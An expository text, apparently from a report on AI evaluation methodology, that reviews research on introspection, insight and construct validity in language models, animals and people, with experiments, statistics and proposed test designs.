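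In another experiment, which didn't mention injections to the model, Lindsey forced it to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the right one only after the forced word, did not have this effect. The model seems to consult its earlier activations when it judges whether it intended something. It may instead have recalculated what word would fit, using activations that the injection had changed. Lindsey regards the two possibilities as ends of a spectrum.

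### Whether a simpler process could give the same reports

Singh and colleagues accept that the injection experiment tests for privileged access, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But they object that introspection in a strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, in which a system represents something about its own states, such as "my processing has changed". A *first-order* process only uses or reacts to a state. For example, every language model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, which is not considered introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections without representing them as injections, and its reports could be identical to those of a system that monitored itself.

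They tested one such explanation, that models detect only that something is unusual. Besides trials with an injection and trials with no intervention, they ran trials with a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, which manipulates the input without directly altering the activations. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", the open model Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, but in only 10.9% of those with a real injection. Neither answer correctly described a manipulated prompt, so the researchers also ran trials with a third option, prompt manipulation. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer under one wording of the instructions.

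| What the researchers did | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. Most of that difference came from its detecting real injections more often (78% of trials, compared with 45% for manipulated prompts). When it detected something, it answered "injection" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the manipulated prompts. It could therefore distinguish the two only slightly, if at all, and the other models did no better.

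The results don't transfer directly to Claude. Singh and colleagues could not run the experiment on Anthropic's models because it requires access to the models' activations. The open models also detected injections best at very early layers (layer 2 of about 80 in the main results for Llama-3.1-70B), whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through. A change at layer 2 comes before nearly all the processing, so it is almost a change to the input, and a model might well confuse it with a manipulated prompt. Running all three conditions on Claude at the later layer would be a fairer test.

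The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the data. Lindsey claims only a functional ability and says he has not directly demonstrated metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but think the term "introspective awareness" suggests more than that. They also say a model could pass their own test without second-order computation. Evidence from inside the network would be stronger, for example a single signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses to hedge or correct itself.

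According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises a different objection, that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and often guess a common word. Opus 4.1 named the right concept in its successful trials. But the injected pattern itself makes the word for that concept more likely, so a model that has already said "yes" might name it without further insight.

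A more recent study, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), gives some support to Lindsey's side, though it doesn't directly address the criticism. It reports that the parts of a model that detect anomalies also help the model report signals that arise naturally. If so, anomaly detection may be part of a more general ability to report internal states rather than a rival explanation of the reports. The study leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

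Some experiments fail at an earlier point because the input already contains the answer. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which they took as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of the words before any further processing, and the classifier did at least as well as the model. When they replaced the labels with ones that depended on the activations but not on the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label. In the original experiment, the model had apparently learned about the sentences rather than about itself.

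### Control of internal states

Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model he tested, the activations matched the pattern for the word more closely when the model was told to think about it. Both instructions contain the word, so reading it can't explain the difference. In Opus 4.1, the match disappeared by the last layer, so the word was present during processing but did not affect the output. But a model may follow the instruction using the same mechanisms it uses to prepare to write about aquariums, and Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

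Aoki and colleagues adapted *neurofeedback*, a method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score without knowing what it measures. A language model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and get as high a score as possible, without being told what the score measured. A program computed the score by reading the model's activations and estimating, for example, how positive the sentence was. More positive activations raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another, and in a third the score was random. Because the sentence was fixed, the model couldn't improve its score by writing something more cheerful.

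The researchers tested four open models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five layers. They measured both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference between the first two conditions was significant in the predicted direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effect sizes were small (below 0.5 on the usual scales). For sentiment at the middle layer, the activations became more positive in all three conditions, even when the score was random.

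Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 45 significant results. But the scores themselves might explain some of them. If the program already rates a sentence as slightly positive, the model will receive mostly high scores when positivity counts in its favour and mostly low scores when it counts against it. A series of high scores resembles praise, which might make the activations more positive without any attempt at control. This would fit with sentiment producing 24 of the 45 significant results. Random scores don't rule this out, because they average about 50. An evaluator could check by replaying one session's scores in another, where they no longer depend on what the model does.

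### What the evidence supports for each component

There is some evidence that the components are separate. Ackerman found that the models good at avoiding their earlier answers were not the ones that delegated well. In Opus 4.1, injections affected judgements about a forced word at a different layer from the one at which the model best detected injected thoughts. Even a single component may combine several abilities. Across the ten models in Introspect-Bench, scores for predicting a moral choice correlate at .56 with scores for predicting a word and at about zero with scores for reconstructing a prompt, though with so few models either figure could be far off.

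An evaluator could defend the following claims:

- *Stored facts*: Models have them and can acquire them from training on their own choices as well as from text. They are not evidence of introspection.
- *Calibrated confidence*: Some models act on a weak signal of whether they will be right, beyond what the visible difficulty of the question explains. Whether that signal comes from their current state or from learned facts about their abilities is unknown.
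- *Prediction of one's own behaviour*: After training, models can predict simple properties of short outputs better than a different model with the same examples. Nobody has yet shown that they would beat a near-twin.
- *Detection of internal states*: Opus 4.1 sometimes detected and named a concept that a researcher had put into its activations. It usually failed, and the experiments don't establish that it represented the state as its own.
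- *Control of internal states*: Models can change their activations when a prompt names the target. When the target is hidden, the changes are small and inconsistent, and may not be control at all.

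## Worked example: insight

Insight, in the everyday sense, is suddenly seeing the answer to a problem that had seemed impossible. Once researchers split it into parts, there may be no distinct construct left, because the parts often occur without one another and ordinary learning can produce some of them.

The scientific debate goes back to Wolfgang Köhler, who described problem solving in chimpanzees in 1917. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) retells his best-known case. Köhler placed a banana too high to reach in the corner of a room and left a small crate on the floor, about 2.5 metres from the spot below the banana. Six chimpanzees jumped for it and failed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of that spot, sprang up and tore the banana down. The pause, the sudden start and the smooth performance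 seemed to show that animals don't always solve problems by trial and error, and that explaining how they do it requires something like "insight".

### Pigeons and the banana

Epstein and colleagues suspected that the solution required two skills the chimpanzees already had, pushing objects towards a target and climbing on them to reach something else. Pigeons normally do neither, so the researchers could control which skills each bird learned.

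They taught some birds to push a cardboard box towards a green spot that appeared at random places along the wall. This took between one and eight weeks, and the banana, a small model, was never present. Separately, the birds learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck the banana hanging above it. The researchers also left most birds alone with an unreachable banana until they stopped jumping and flying at it. In the main test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green spot. Eleven birds took part, with five kinds of training:

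| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking | 4 | All solved the problem |
| The same, but without unlearning to jump and fly at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew at it for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Pushing without a target, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly; one stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes, climbed and pecked |
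| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, no climbing | 2 | Failed even with the box already under the banana |

The first three birds to succeed looked confused initially, turning back and forth between the banana and the box. Then each rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, corrected its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The fourth took 24 minutes, apparently because of the bright lights used for filming, and solved the problem within four minutes of the researchers dimming them.

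All five birds with both skills succeeded, as did one of the other six, probably by accident. The groups were tiny, but the experiment is a good example of testing components by intervention, because birds did not find the efficient solution when either skill was missing. It also shows that a sudden, direct and novel solution, which met Köhler's criteria for insight, can depend on skills that an animal learned separately through rewards. An observer who saw only the test would have missed this. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) reported a later experiment in which one bird combined four trained skills, including opening a door to get at the box.

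The hardest thing to explain is why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, when they had only ever pushed towards a green spot. Epstein and colleagues say this is unclear, though they can account for the end of the performance, because pushing the box under the banana recreated the scene in which the birds had learned to climb. Birds that had learned to push but not to peck the banana didn't push towards it until they had also learned to peck it, so the banana apparently had to matter to them first. The researchers suggest that the birds treated the spot and the banana as alike because of their role, not their appearance. That describes the step from spot to banana without explaining how a pigeon makes it, and someone who believes in insight could argue that insight happens there. The experiment also doesn't show that Köhler's chimpanzees solved their problem in the same way.

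The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth assessed the animal evidence in 2012. She pointed out that nobody can test an animal for the feeling of "aha", but researchers can study the processes behind insightful behaviour. For her, the central question was whether a distinctive process, insight, produces that behaviour, and she thought some claims about animals had confused it with other kinds of problem solving. She credited work on string pulling and other physical problems, mainly in birds, with finding new examples of insightful behaviour and clarifying how experience contributes to it. Even those examples are open to dispute. According to a 2013 paper in *Animal Cognition*, birds that pull up food on a string may rely on immediate visual feedback rather than planning. Seeing the food come closer with each pull could lead a bird to keep pulling, even if it never worked out the solution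 in advance.

### Four parts of human insight

People can report what solving a problem feels like, so psychologists can separate more components of insight. The riddle "What gets wetter the more it dries?" helps explain them.

- *Impasse* is being stuck, with no idea what to try next.
- *Restructuring* is a change in how the solver represents the problem. Most people take "dries" to mean "becomes dry". If it means "makes other things dry", the answer is a towel.
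- *Sudden solution* means that the answer arrives all at once and not in steps.
- The *"aha" experience* is the feeling that comes with the answer.

In the classical theory, these components occur together, and the "aha" feeling signals a restructuring that leads to the right answer. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, tested the last part of that claim. They showed 70 students short films of 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. After each solution, students rated their "aha" experience from 0 to 100, along with six other aspects, such as how sudden and pleasant it was. The students never learned whether their solutions were right.

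Of the students' 1,778 solutions, 654 were correct and 1,124 were wrong. The average "aha" rating was 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones, so the feeling carries some information. But 417 of the wrong solutions (37%) had a higher rating than the average correct one. If about half of the correct solutions (roughly 330) also exceeded that average, a strong "aha" accompanied a wrong answer more often than a right one in this experiment. The tricks were difficult, and the researchers had encouraged students to answer even when unsure, so the proportion would be different with easier problems. Danek and Wiley also counted a solution as wrong if it lacked a key element, so some "false insights" may have included a useful restructuring.

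Pleasure, suddenness and certainty predicted the "aha" rating for both right and wrong solutions. The results for suddenness and certainty are less informative because the instructions had described an "aha" moment as a solution that comes suddenly and feels right without checking. Pleasure, the strongest predictor, was not in that description.

The other components do not always occur together either. Danek and Wiley cite a study in which people repeatedly rated how close they felt to a solution. The ratings jumped suddenly before 76% of the correct solutions, but also before 52% of the wrong ones. Solutions to magic tricks that needed only one realisation seemed more sudden than solutions that needed further steps (55.7 against 47.1), yet the "aha" ratings did not differ. Suddenness therefore depends partly on how much work remains after the restructuring. Another study they cite, on impasse,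 found that people who felt more stuck reported weaker "aha" experiences.

There is still evidence that some of the parts are connected. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* reviews findings that people remember solutions better when they came with an "aha", an effect some researchers attribute to restructuring. A loose connection like this would justify studying the parts together, but not inferring one from another.

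### Which parts apply to a language model

Restructuring is the most promising component for an evaluator because it predicts behaviour. A solver who has found a new way to read a problem should be able to solve others that need the same reading. An evaluator can look for impasse by checking whether a model keeps returning to the same wrong idea in the text it writes before its answer. To test whether a solution is sudden, an evaluator could measure the probability an open model assigns to the right answer after each sentence of its reasoning, and see whether it jumps or climbs gradually.

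The "aha" experience can't yet be measured in models. They have learned from human text in which people exclaim when they solve something, so an "Aha!" in the output is not evidence of a feeling. Leaving the experience out resembles Burnell and colleagues' approach to creativity, which tests the contributing processes rather than the whole.

Most tests based on insight problems score only the answers. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 Japanese children's riddles, which rely on puns, readings of numbers, hidden instructions and taking written characters apart. On 120 of them, models that reason before answering averaged 17.6% correct and other models 7.6%. The 126 people who each tried 20 of these riddles averaged 52.9%, and only GPT-5, the newest model, came close.

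The average human score is a poor guide to what a typical person can do, because scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. Mizumoto and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with insight. But in an online survey, people with perfect scores may have known the riddles or looked them up, and people with no correct answers may not have tried.

The study does separate finding an answer from accepting it. In four models with usable reasoning texts, between 5% and 39% of wrong answers followed a text that contained the right one. For Grok 4, this happened in 48 of 122 wrong answers. Mizumoto and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since a model may have expressed the right idea in other words. The figures could also be too high, because a program searched the text for the answer, and a short word can appear there without the model proposing it. Either way, they concern how a model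 checks candidate answers and don't show how it found the right one, which could be by restructuring the riddle, trying many puns or remembering the answer.

### Changes of mind

Some reasoning models write "wait" in the middle of a solution and start again, which looks like restructuring. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) studied such shifts in more than a million solutions, mostly from small open models that they trained on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. GPT-4o judged that about 6.3% of the solutions abandoned one strategy for another. In the model they studied most, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for those without one. They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for models to correct themselves.

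The overall gap exaggerates the harm. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which this model almost never solved, with or without a shift. In mathematics, solutions with a shift were right much less often (14%, compared with 33%), but in crosswords they were right more often (20%, compared with 10%). The crossword advantage was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the clue and the temperature setting. Still, the evidence against insight is weakest in cryptic crosswords, which are the most relevant of the three tasks because the solver has to stop reading the clue as an ordinary sentence. The method also relies on phrases such as "wait", so it would miss a model that reinterpreted a clue without using such a phrase.

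Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, come closer to measuring restructuring. They gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which the layout of words or pictures encodes a phrase. The word "stand" above the letter "I", for instance, means "I understand". They divided each model's reasoning into steps and gave its state after each step a quality score:

Q = (answer + evidence + consistency) / 3

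Each part is scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has the wrong answer (0), has used half of the clues (0.5) and can partly justify its answer from them (0.5). Its score is 0.33. If it then takes the position of the words into account and solves the puzzle, its score rises to 1. The change counts as a useful revision only if the model keeps it.

The models solved between 14.2% and 57.2% of the puzzles, and they abandoned between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states they found. Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, abandoning 653 of 1,084. Of the texts in which a model identified a conflict in its reasoning, 33% to 67% contained no useful revision afterwards.

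Guo and colleagues tested two of the models to separate letting go of a wrong idea from finding a better one. They stopped each model at a wrong candidate and let it continue either with or without its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the rate at which Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong candidate fell from 56.7% to 25.0%, but its rate of correct answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% (6 to 11 of 60 puzzles). Qwen 3.8 Max showed the same pattern. Escaping a fixed idea seems to be a different problem from restructuring, although the counts are too small to be sure.

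AhaPro still doesn't isolate restructuring, because a model can raise its score just by noticing a clue it had overlooked. In another experiment, describing the picture to three models improved their accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Also telling them what kind of trick the puzzle used changed accuracy by only +5, +1 and −2 points. Many apparent failures of insight may therefore be failures to meet an auxiliary demand, seeing the picture properly.

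### Memorised puzzles

A model that answers "a towel" may have reinterpreted "dries", or it may have read the riddle many times. Mizumoto and colleagues allowed no web searches and argue that their models would have scored much higher if they had memorised the riddles. That argument is reasonable for the average score, but the models could still have memorised the riddles they got right, because the riddles were on a public website. The team plans to add riddles from books that are not online. Guo and colleagues took their puzzles from websites and earlier studies, and acknowledge that correct answers can't show whether a model had already seen the puzzles. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reduced this risk in two of their three tasks by generating the Rush Hour boards and the crossword clues used for testing.

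Writing new puzzles by hand is slow. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 19 new word puzzles, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. It also used Connections, a daily newspaper game in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. According to *Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025), the game appeals to evaluators because tempting but false groups can defeat a fixed strategy. Dropping such a group resembles restructuring. But the FlagEval report found that many models without a thinking mode wrote very long texts listing every possible common category. A model that does this can succeed by search instead of restructuring.

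Altering a puzzle is an easy way to check whether a model is relying on memory. If a model still answers "a towel" when asked what gets *drier*, rather than wetter, the more it dries, it is reciting. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) similarly changed familiar problems so that they had no solution. Without extra help, no model scored above 15% on these.

### A test for restructuring

None of these studies shows that a model solved a problem because it came to represent the problem differently. Matchstick arithmetic could test this. The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals made of sticks and has to make it true by moving one stick. In VI = VII + I, moving a stick between the numerals gives VII = VI + I. The solution to III = III + III is less obvious. The solver has to turn the plus sign into an equals sign to get III = III = III. Solvers who assume that only the numerals can change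 will not find it.

Researchers have already built much of what the test needs. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gave language models matchstick puzzles and used programs to generate the puzzles and check the answers. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) treated people's first success as the sign of restructuring, then gave them puzzles that either could or could not be solved the same way.

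An evaluator could combine these designs, using invented number symbols instead of Roman numerals to make recall less likely. The model first solves several numeral puzzles, which encourage the assumption that only numerals change, and then gets a mixture of numeral and sign puzzles. Both types need about the same number of possible moves, so that they are equally hard for a simple program that solves them without insight by trying every move. A model with the wrong assumption would do worse only on the sign puzzles.

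Suppose the model solves 85% of the numeral puzzles and 20% of the sign puzzles. The evaluator then tells one copy that the signs are also made of sticks, and gives another copy an irrelevant hint of the same length. If the first copy's score rises to 75% on sign puzzles and doesn't change on numeral puzzles, while the second copy still solves 20% of the sign puzzles, the model could already do everything except represent the problem the right way.

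To test whether the model can make that change by itself, the evaluator gives a third copy no hint and waits for it to solve a sign puzzle. The copy's score before that first success is zero by definition, so the evaluator should compare its later score with the original 20%. If it solves about 75% of new sign puzzles afterwards, it has probably found the new representation and kept it. If it still solves 20%, its first success was probably a lucky move. A fourth copy should practise only numeral puzzles for the same length of time, to show how much practice alone contributes.

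The evaluator should then repeat the test with new riddles or rebuses. If models that restructure matchstick puzzles can't do the same with words, restructuring may itself be more than one ability.

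## Deciding whether the construct names a real capacity

An evaluator could split restructuring into ever smaller abilities without learning whether "insight" names a real capacity. The same is true of planning, situational awareness and self-modelling. All four began as folk categories, and a sceptic can object that such categories describe how people talk about minds rather than how minds work.

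A model's score on one planning test is evidence about how it will do on others if "planning" names a real capacity, but it is evidence of little beyond that test if the word only groups tasks that look alike to people.

A sceptic can argue that everyday mental terms may not match any mechanism, that tests of one construct often disagree even in humans, that the components are folk categories too, and that human categories may not fit machines.

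### Everyday terms and mechanisms

People talked about memory and plans long before anyone studied brains or computers, so nothing guarantees that each of these words corresponds to one mechanism. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack and the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi have both written about *cognitive ontology*, the question of which mental categories science should recognise. The most radical answer is eliminativism, which would drop everyday mental terms from science if they match nothing in the mind, as chemists dropped phlogiston. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions the philosopher Paul Churchland's 1981 work in connection with a related idea, that explanations based on brain processes compete with those based on beliefs and desires.

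Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that low-level and psychological explanations have to compete. A woman may reach for a glass because she is thirsty and also because certain nerves fired. In the same way, a language model's answer always results from multiplying matrices, whether or not it also results from planning. The low-level explanation is true but predicts very little, since it fits right and wrong answers equally well. But if a model passed a test because it understands what other people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability, and an evaluator can check whether it does.

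A category can also be real without having a single mechanism behind it. On an account associated with the philosopher Richard Boyd, a category can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Planning would be a real category in this sense if models that foresee the effects of their actions also tended to keep track of constraints and revise failed plans, even if a different part of the network did each job. The evaluator would have to show that these properties occur together, including in models nobody has tested yet.

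Everyday usage can help researchers decide which cluster to look for. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of plants. Biologists corrected the everyday category by excluding kelp, but everyday usage still helped them choose among the several natural groups that "plant" might have referred to. Viridiplantae, the group of all green plants, fits the word much better than narrower groups such as chlorophyta, which leave out many things that people call plants.

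However, some useful words don't pick out a natural category the way "plant" does. Gardeners know what they mean by "weed", but no biological trait separates weeds from other plants, because a plant is a weed only if someone doesn't want it there. We can't tell from everyday usage alone whether "situational awareness" is more like "plant" or "weed".

*Deflating Deflationism* also offers less support for the constructs in AI evaluation than it may seem to, because its defence of everyday usage mainly concerns beliefs and desires, which have fairly undemanding definitions. It gives everyday usage much less weight for more demanding states, among which it includes rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and consciousness. Planning and insight seem closer to these more demanding states. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that science might have to give up a folk concept if models' failures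 to generalise, or facts about their training, completely broke the link between their behaviour and the supposed mental state.

### When tests disagree even in people

Psychologists have studied *self-regulation*, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals, with tasks and questionnaires. In tasks, people might have to stop a movement they have already begun or choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. In questionnaires, they describe how impulsive or persistent they are. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires to 522 people online and calculated 193 measures from the results. If both kinds of test measured self-regulation, the task measures should have correlated with the questionnaire measures, but the correlations were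 weak and neither set could predict the other.

The researchers therefore ran a separate factor analysis for each. They also checked how well the resulting scores predicted eight outcomes in people's lives, including binge drinking, obesity, mental health and income.

| | Tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measures | 129 | 64 |
| Number of factors | 5 | 12 |
| Variation in the measures that the factors explained | 23% | 58% |
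| The same, adjusted for measurement error | 68% | 86% |
| Average correlation of factor scores between two sessions | .82 | .86 |
| Average variation in outcomes that the scores predicted | 1% | 10% |
| Variation predicted for the best-predicted outcome | 6% | 29% |

Single tasks gave unstable results, but the factor scores that combined them were almost as stable as those from the questionnaires, so noise can't explain why the tasks predicted so little. The questionnaires may have predicted more partly because participants also reported the outcomes themselves. A man who knows that he drinks heavily may describe himself as impulsive because of it, and his answers would then predict his drinking without measuring a trait that causes it.

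Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that self-regulation lacks coherence as a construct and may be only a label for many situations in which people overcome a temptation. They acknowledge that their sample came from a single online platform, that their method detects only linear relationships between pairs of measures, and that they did not record people's circumstances, which might matter a great deal. However, two clusters of questionnaire measures, one about impulsivity and one about long-term goals, formed a common branch, which they consider a reasonable higher-order construct of self-control. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a self-regulation construct that covers both tasks and questionnaires than against self-control as people report it.

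*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a study of German primary-school children, notes that researchers sometimes use one name for different things and different names for nearly the same thing. AI evaluators face a similar risk if one asks a model to rate its own planning, another gives it planning problems to solve, and both call what they measure "planning".

Executive functions, the abilities that regulate goal-directed behaviour, hold together better. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested 137 students on three of them:

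- *shifting* between tasks, such as adding 3 to some numbers and subtracting 3 from others;
- *updating* the contents of working memory as new information arrives;
- *inhibition*, or holding back a dominant response.

The researchers studied three abilities, chosen partly because they could be defined more precisely than something like planning. They tested each ability with three tasks. No two of the nine tasks correlated above .34, but this is hard to interpret because each task also required other skills and some had poor reliability (as low as .31). The researchers therefore used confirmatory factor analysis to estimate what the three tasks for each ability had in common. The estimated abilities correlated with one another between .42 and .63.

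They then compared several possible structures. The table shows how far each was from the data, so lower numbers are better.

| Structure | Misfit (χ²) | Increase over the best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Three related abilities | 20.29 | |
| Updating and inhibition are the same | 24.29 | 4.00 |
| Shifting and inhibition are the same | 29.17 | 8.88 |
| Shifting and updating are the same | 29.35 | 9.06 |
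| All three are the same | 36.17 | 15.88 |
| Three unrelated abilities | 47.03 | 26.74 |

A model with three related abilities fit significantly better than every alternative, so Miyake and colleagues speak of both unity and diversity. But the evidence that updating and inhibition are separate is thin. Treating them as one ability raised chi-square by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for significance. According to *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, a later analysis found that all nine measures depended on a common executive ability. Updating and shifting still made separate contributions, but inhibition did not.

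The best reply to the sceptic is that some purposes require only partial unity. Correlations of .42 to .63 mean that two abilities share between 18% and 40% of their variation. If a person does badly on all three, we can reasonably expect them to have trouble with other tasks that require self-control. But the correlations are too weak to predict one ability from another. Even with perfect measurements, knowing a person's inhibition would reduce the typical error in predicting their shifting by about 9% at a correlation of .42 and about 22% at .63. The true correlations are also uncertain because the sample was only 137 students. The 95% confidence interval for shifting and inhibition runs from .09 to .76, so the two could share almost none of their variation or more than half of it.

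How much unity is enough therefore depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that wants to exclude models with generally poor control could use a combined score, while a developer who wants to know which ability to train needs separate scores. Self-regulation has too little unity across tasks and questionnaires for either purpose.

### Whether the components are any better

"Updating" and "inhibition" are everyday words too, so a sceptic can say that splitting a construct only moves the problem to its components. Expert usage doesn't make the words scientific. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes a kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, so researchers can hold folk theories too.

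Factor analysis alone can't resolve this objection, because people choose the tests and name the factors. Psychologists usually interpret measures from stop-signal tasks as inhibition, but in the self-regulation study these measures belonged to the same factor as estimates of how long people take to perceive a signal and move. Eisenberg and colleagues note that a battery without those estimates would probably have produced a solid factor that everyone called "response inhibition".

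A component can still be worth keeping, whatever its name, if it predicts results that nobody used to define it. Eisenberg and colleagues tested their predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit them. Emotional control alone was enough to predict mental health, while predicting binge drinking took four factors, including risk perception and sensitivity to reward. A single score for self-regulation would have hidden this difference. A factor for control over eating predicted only obesity, but this is less impressive because questions about eating are already closely related to obesity. The executive functions also predicted different results. Performance on a card-sorting test with changing rules depended most on shifting, while performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc puzzle that psychologists often use to test planning, depended most on inhibition.

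An AI evaluator can apply the same standard. Suppose an overall planning score predicts the percentage of software projects that a new model will finish, with an average error of 12 points. Splitting that score into separate ones for drafting and revising is useful if it reduces the error to 9 points, but only adds names if the error stays at 12. The evaluator should hold out whole model families from the fitting and test the predictions on them.

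Researchers can also justify including a component by intervening on it. For example, withholding training in either of two skills kept pigeons from finding the direct way to the banana. Researchers can intervene more precisely in a neural network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or pictures of the board. Researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

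This result doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, because the activations might contain only the list of moves, from which the probe learned to reconstruct the position. Researchers test whether the model uses such a representation by editing the activations. If they change the part that seems to represent one square from black to white, a model that uses this information should choose moves that fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such studies that what a language model writes depends on its internal representations.

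An evaluator could test a component such as noticing errors in the same way, by looking for activations that distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones and then suppressing them. If the model stops finding errors but can still say which line converts hours into minutes, those activations are specific to noticing errors. Suppressing them is essential because, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers can find a feature in a network even if it contributes little to what the network does, which makes it easy to read human categories into a machine.

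Even a component that passes both tests may have the wrong name, because a signal that seems to mark errors might respond to anything unusual. Lin recommends describing capabilities in functional terms. "Finds the faulty line in solutions of up to eight lines" is a narrower claim than "self-monitoring", and other evaluators can check it. There is then no reason to split the component again unless doing so improves prediction or control.

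### Human categories in machines

Even a component with strong support in humans may not exist in a language model. Burnell and colleagues take their ten faculties from human psychology, but they think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. Their taxonomy avoids part of this problem by describing what a system can do rather than how it does it, although the choice of what to test still comes from human psychology.

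Comparing scores between humans and models requires measurement invariance. In terms of item response theory, this means that a person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of answering an item correctly:

P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, model)

Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 1 in drawing analogies. An item has a difficulty of 0 for people, so the person's chance of success is σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. The item also requires something that is hard for the model, such as counting letters, which raises the difficulty for the model to 2. The model's chance of success is then σ(1 − 2) = 0.27. An evaluator who assumed a difficulty of 0 for both would conclude that the model's ability was −1.

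If only some items are harder for models, the evaluator can notice that the order of difficulty differs between the two populations. But if every item is harder by the same amount, the model's answers look exactly like those of a less able test taker. The evaluator then can't detect the mistake from the answers alone and needs control items or an intervention.

Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance, and each supports different claims:

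- *The same tests belong together.* Without this, the component doesn't exist in the same form in both populations.
- *The tests are also equally sensitive to the ability.* The evaluator can then compare relationships, such as how strongly drafting is linked to revising in people and in models.
- *The items are also equally difficult at the same level of ability.* Only then can the evaluator say that a model is better or worse at the component than the average adult.

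The first degree is already in doubt for language models, since Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the tests by a standard set of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues need the third, because they plan to report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty. They ask that people and systems take the tests with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

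Testing people and models under identical conditions is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that the task is equally hard for both. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter-string analogies, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABD. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including these. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without help. People must also track positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the new alphabet.

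An evaluator could test the two explanations by numbering the letters for everyone. If the models' scores recover on the new alphabet, counting was the problem. If they don't, Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation becomes more likely.

In another case, the test conditions favoured people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

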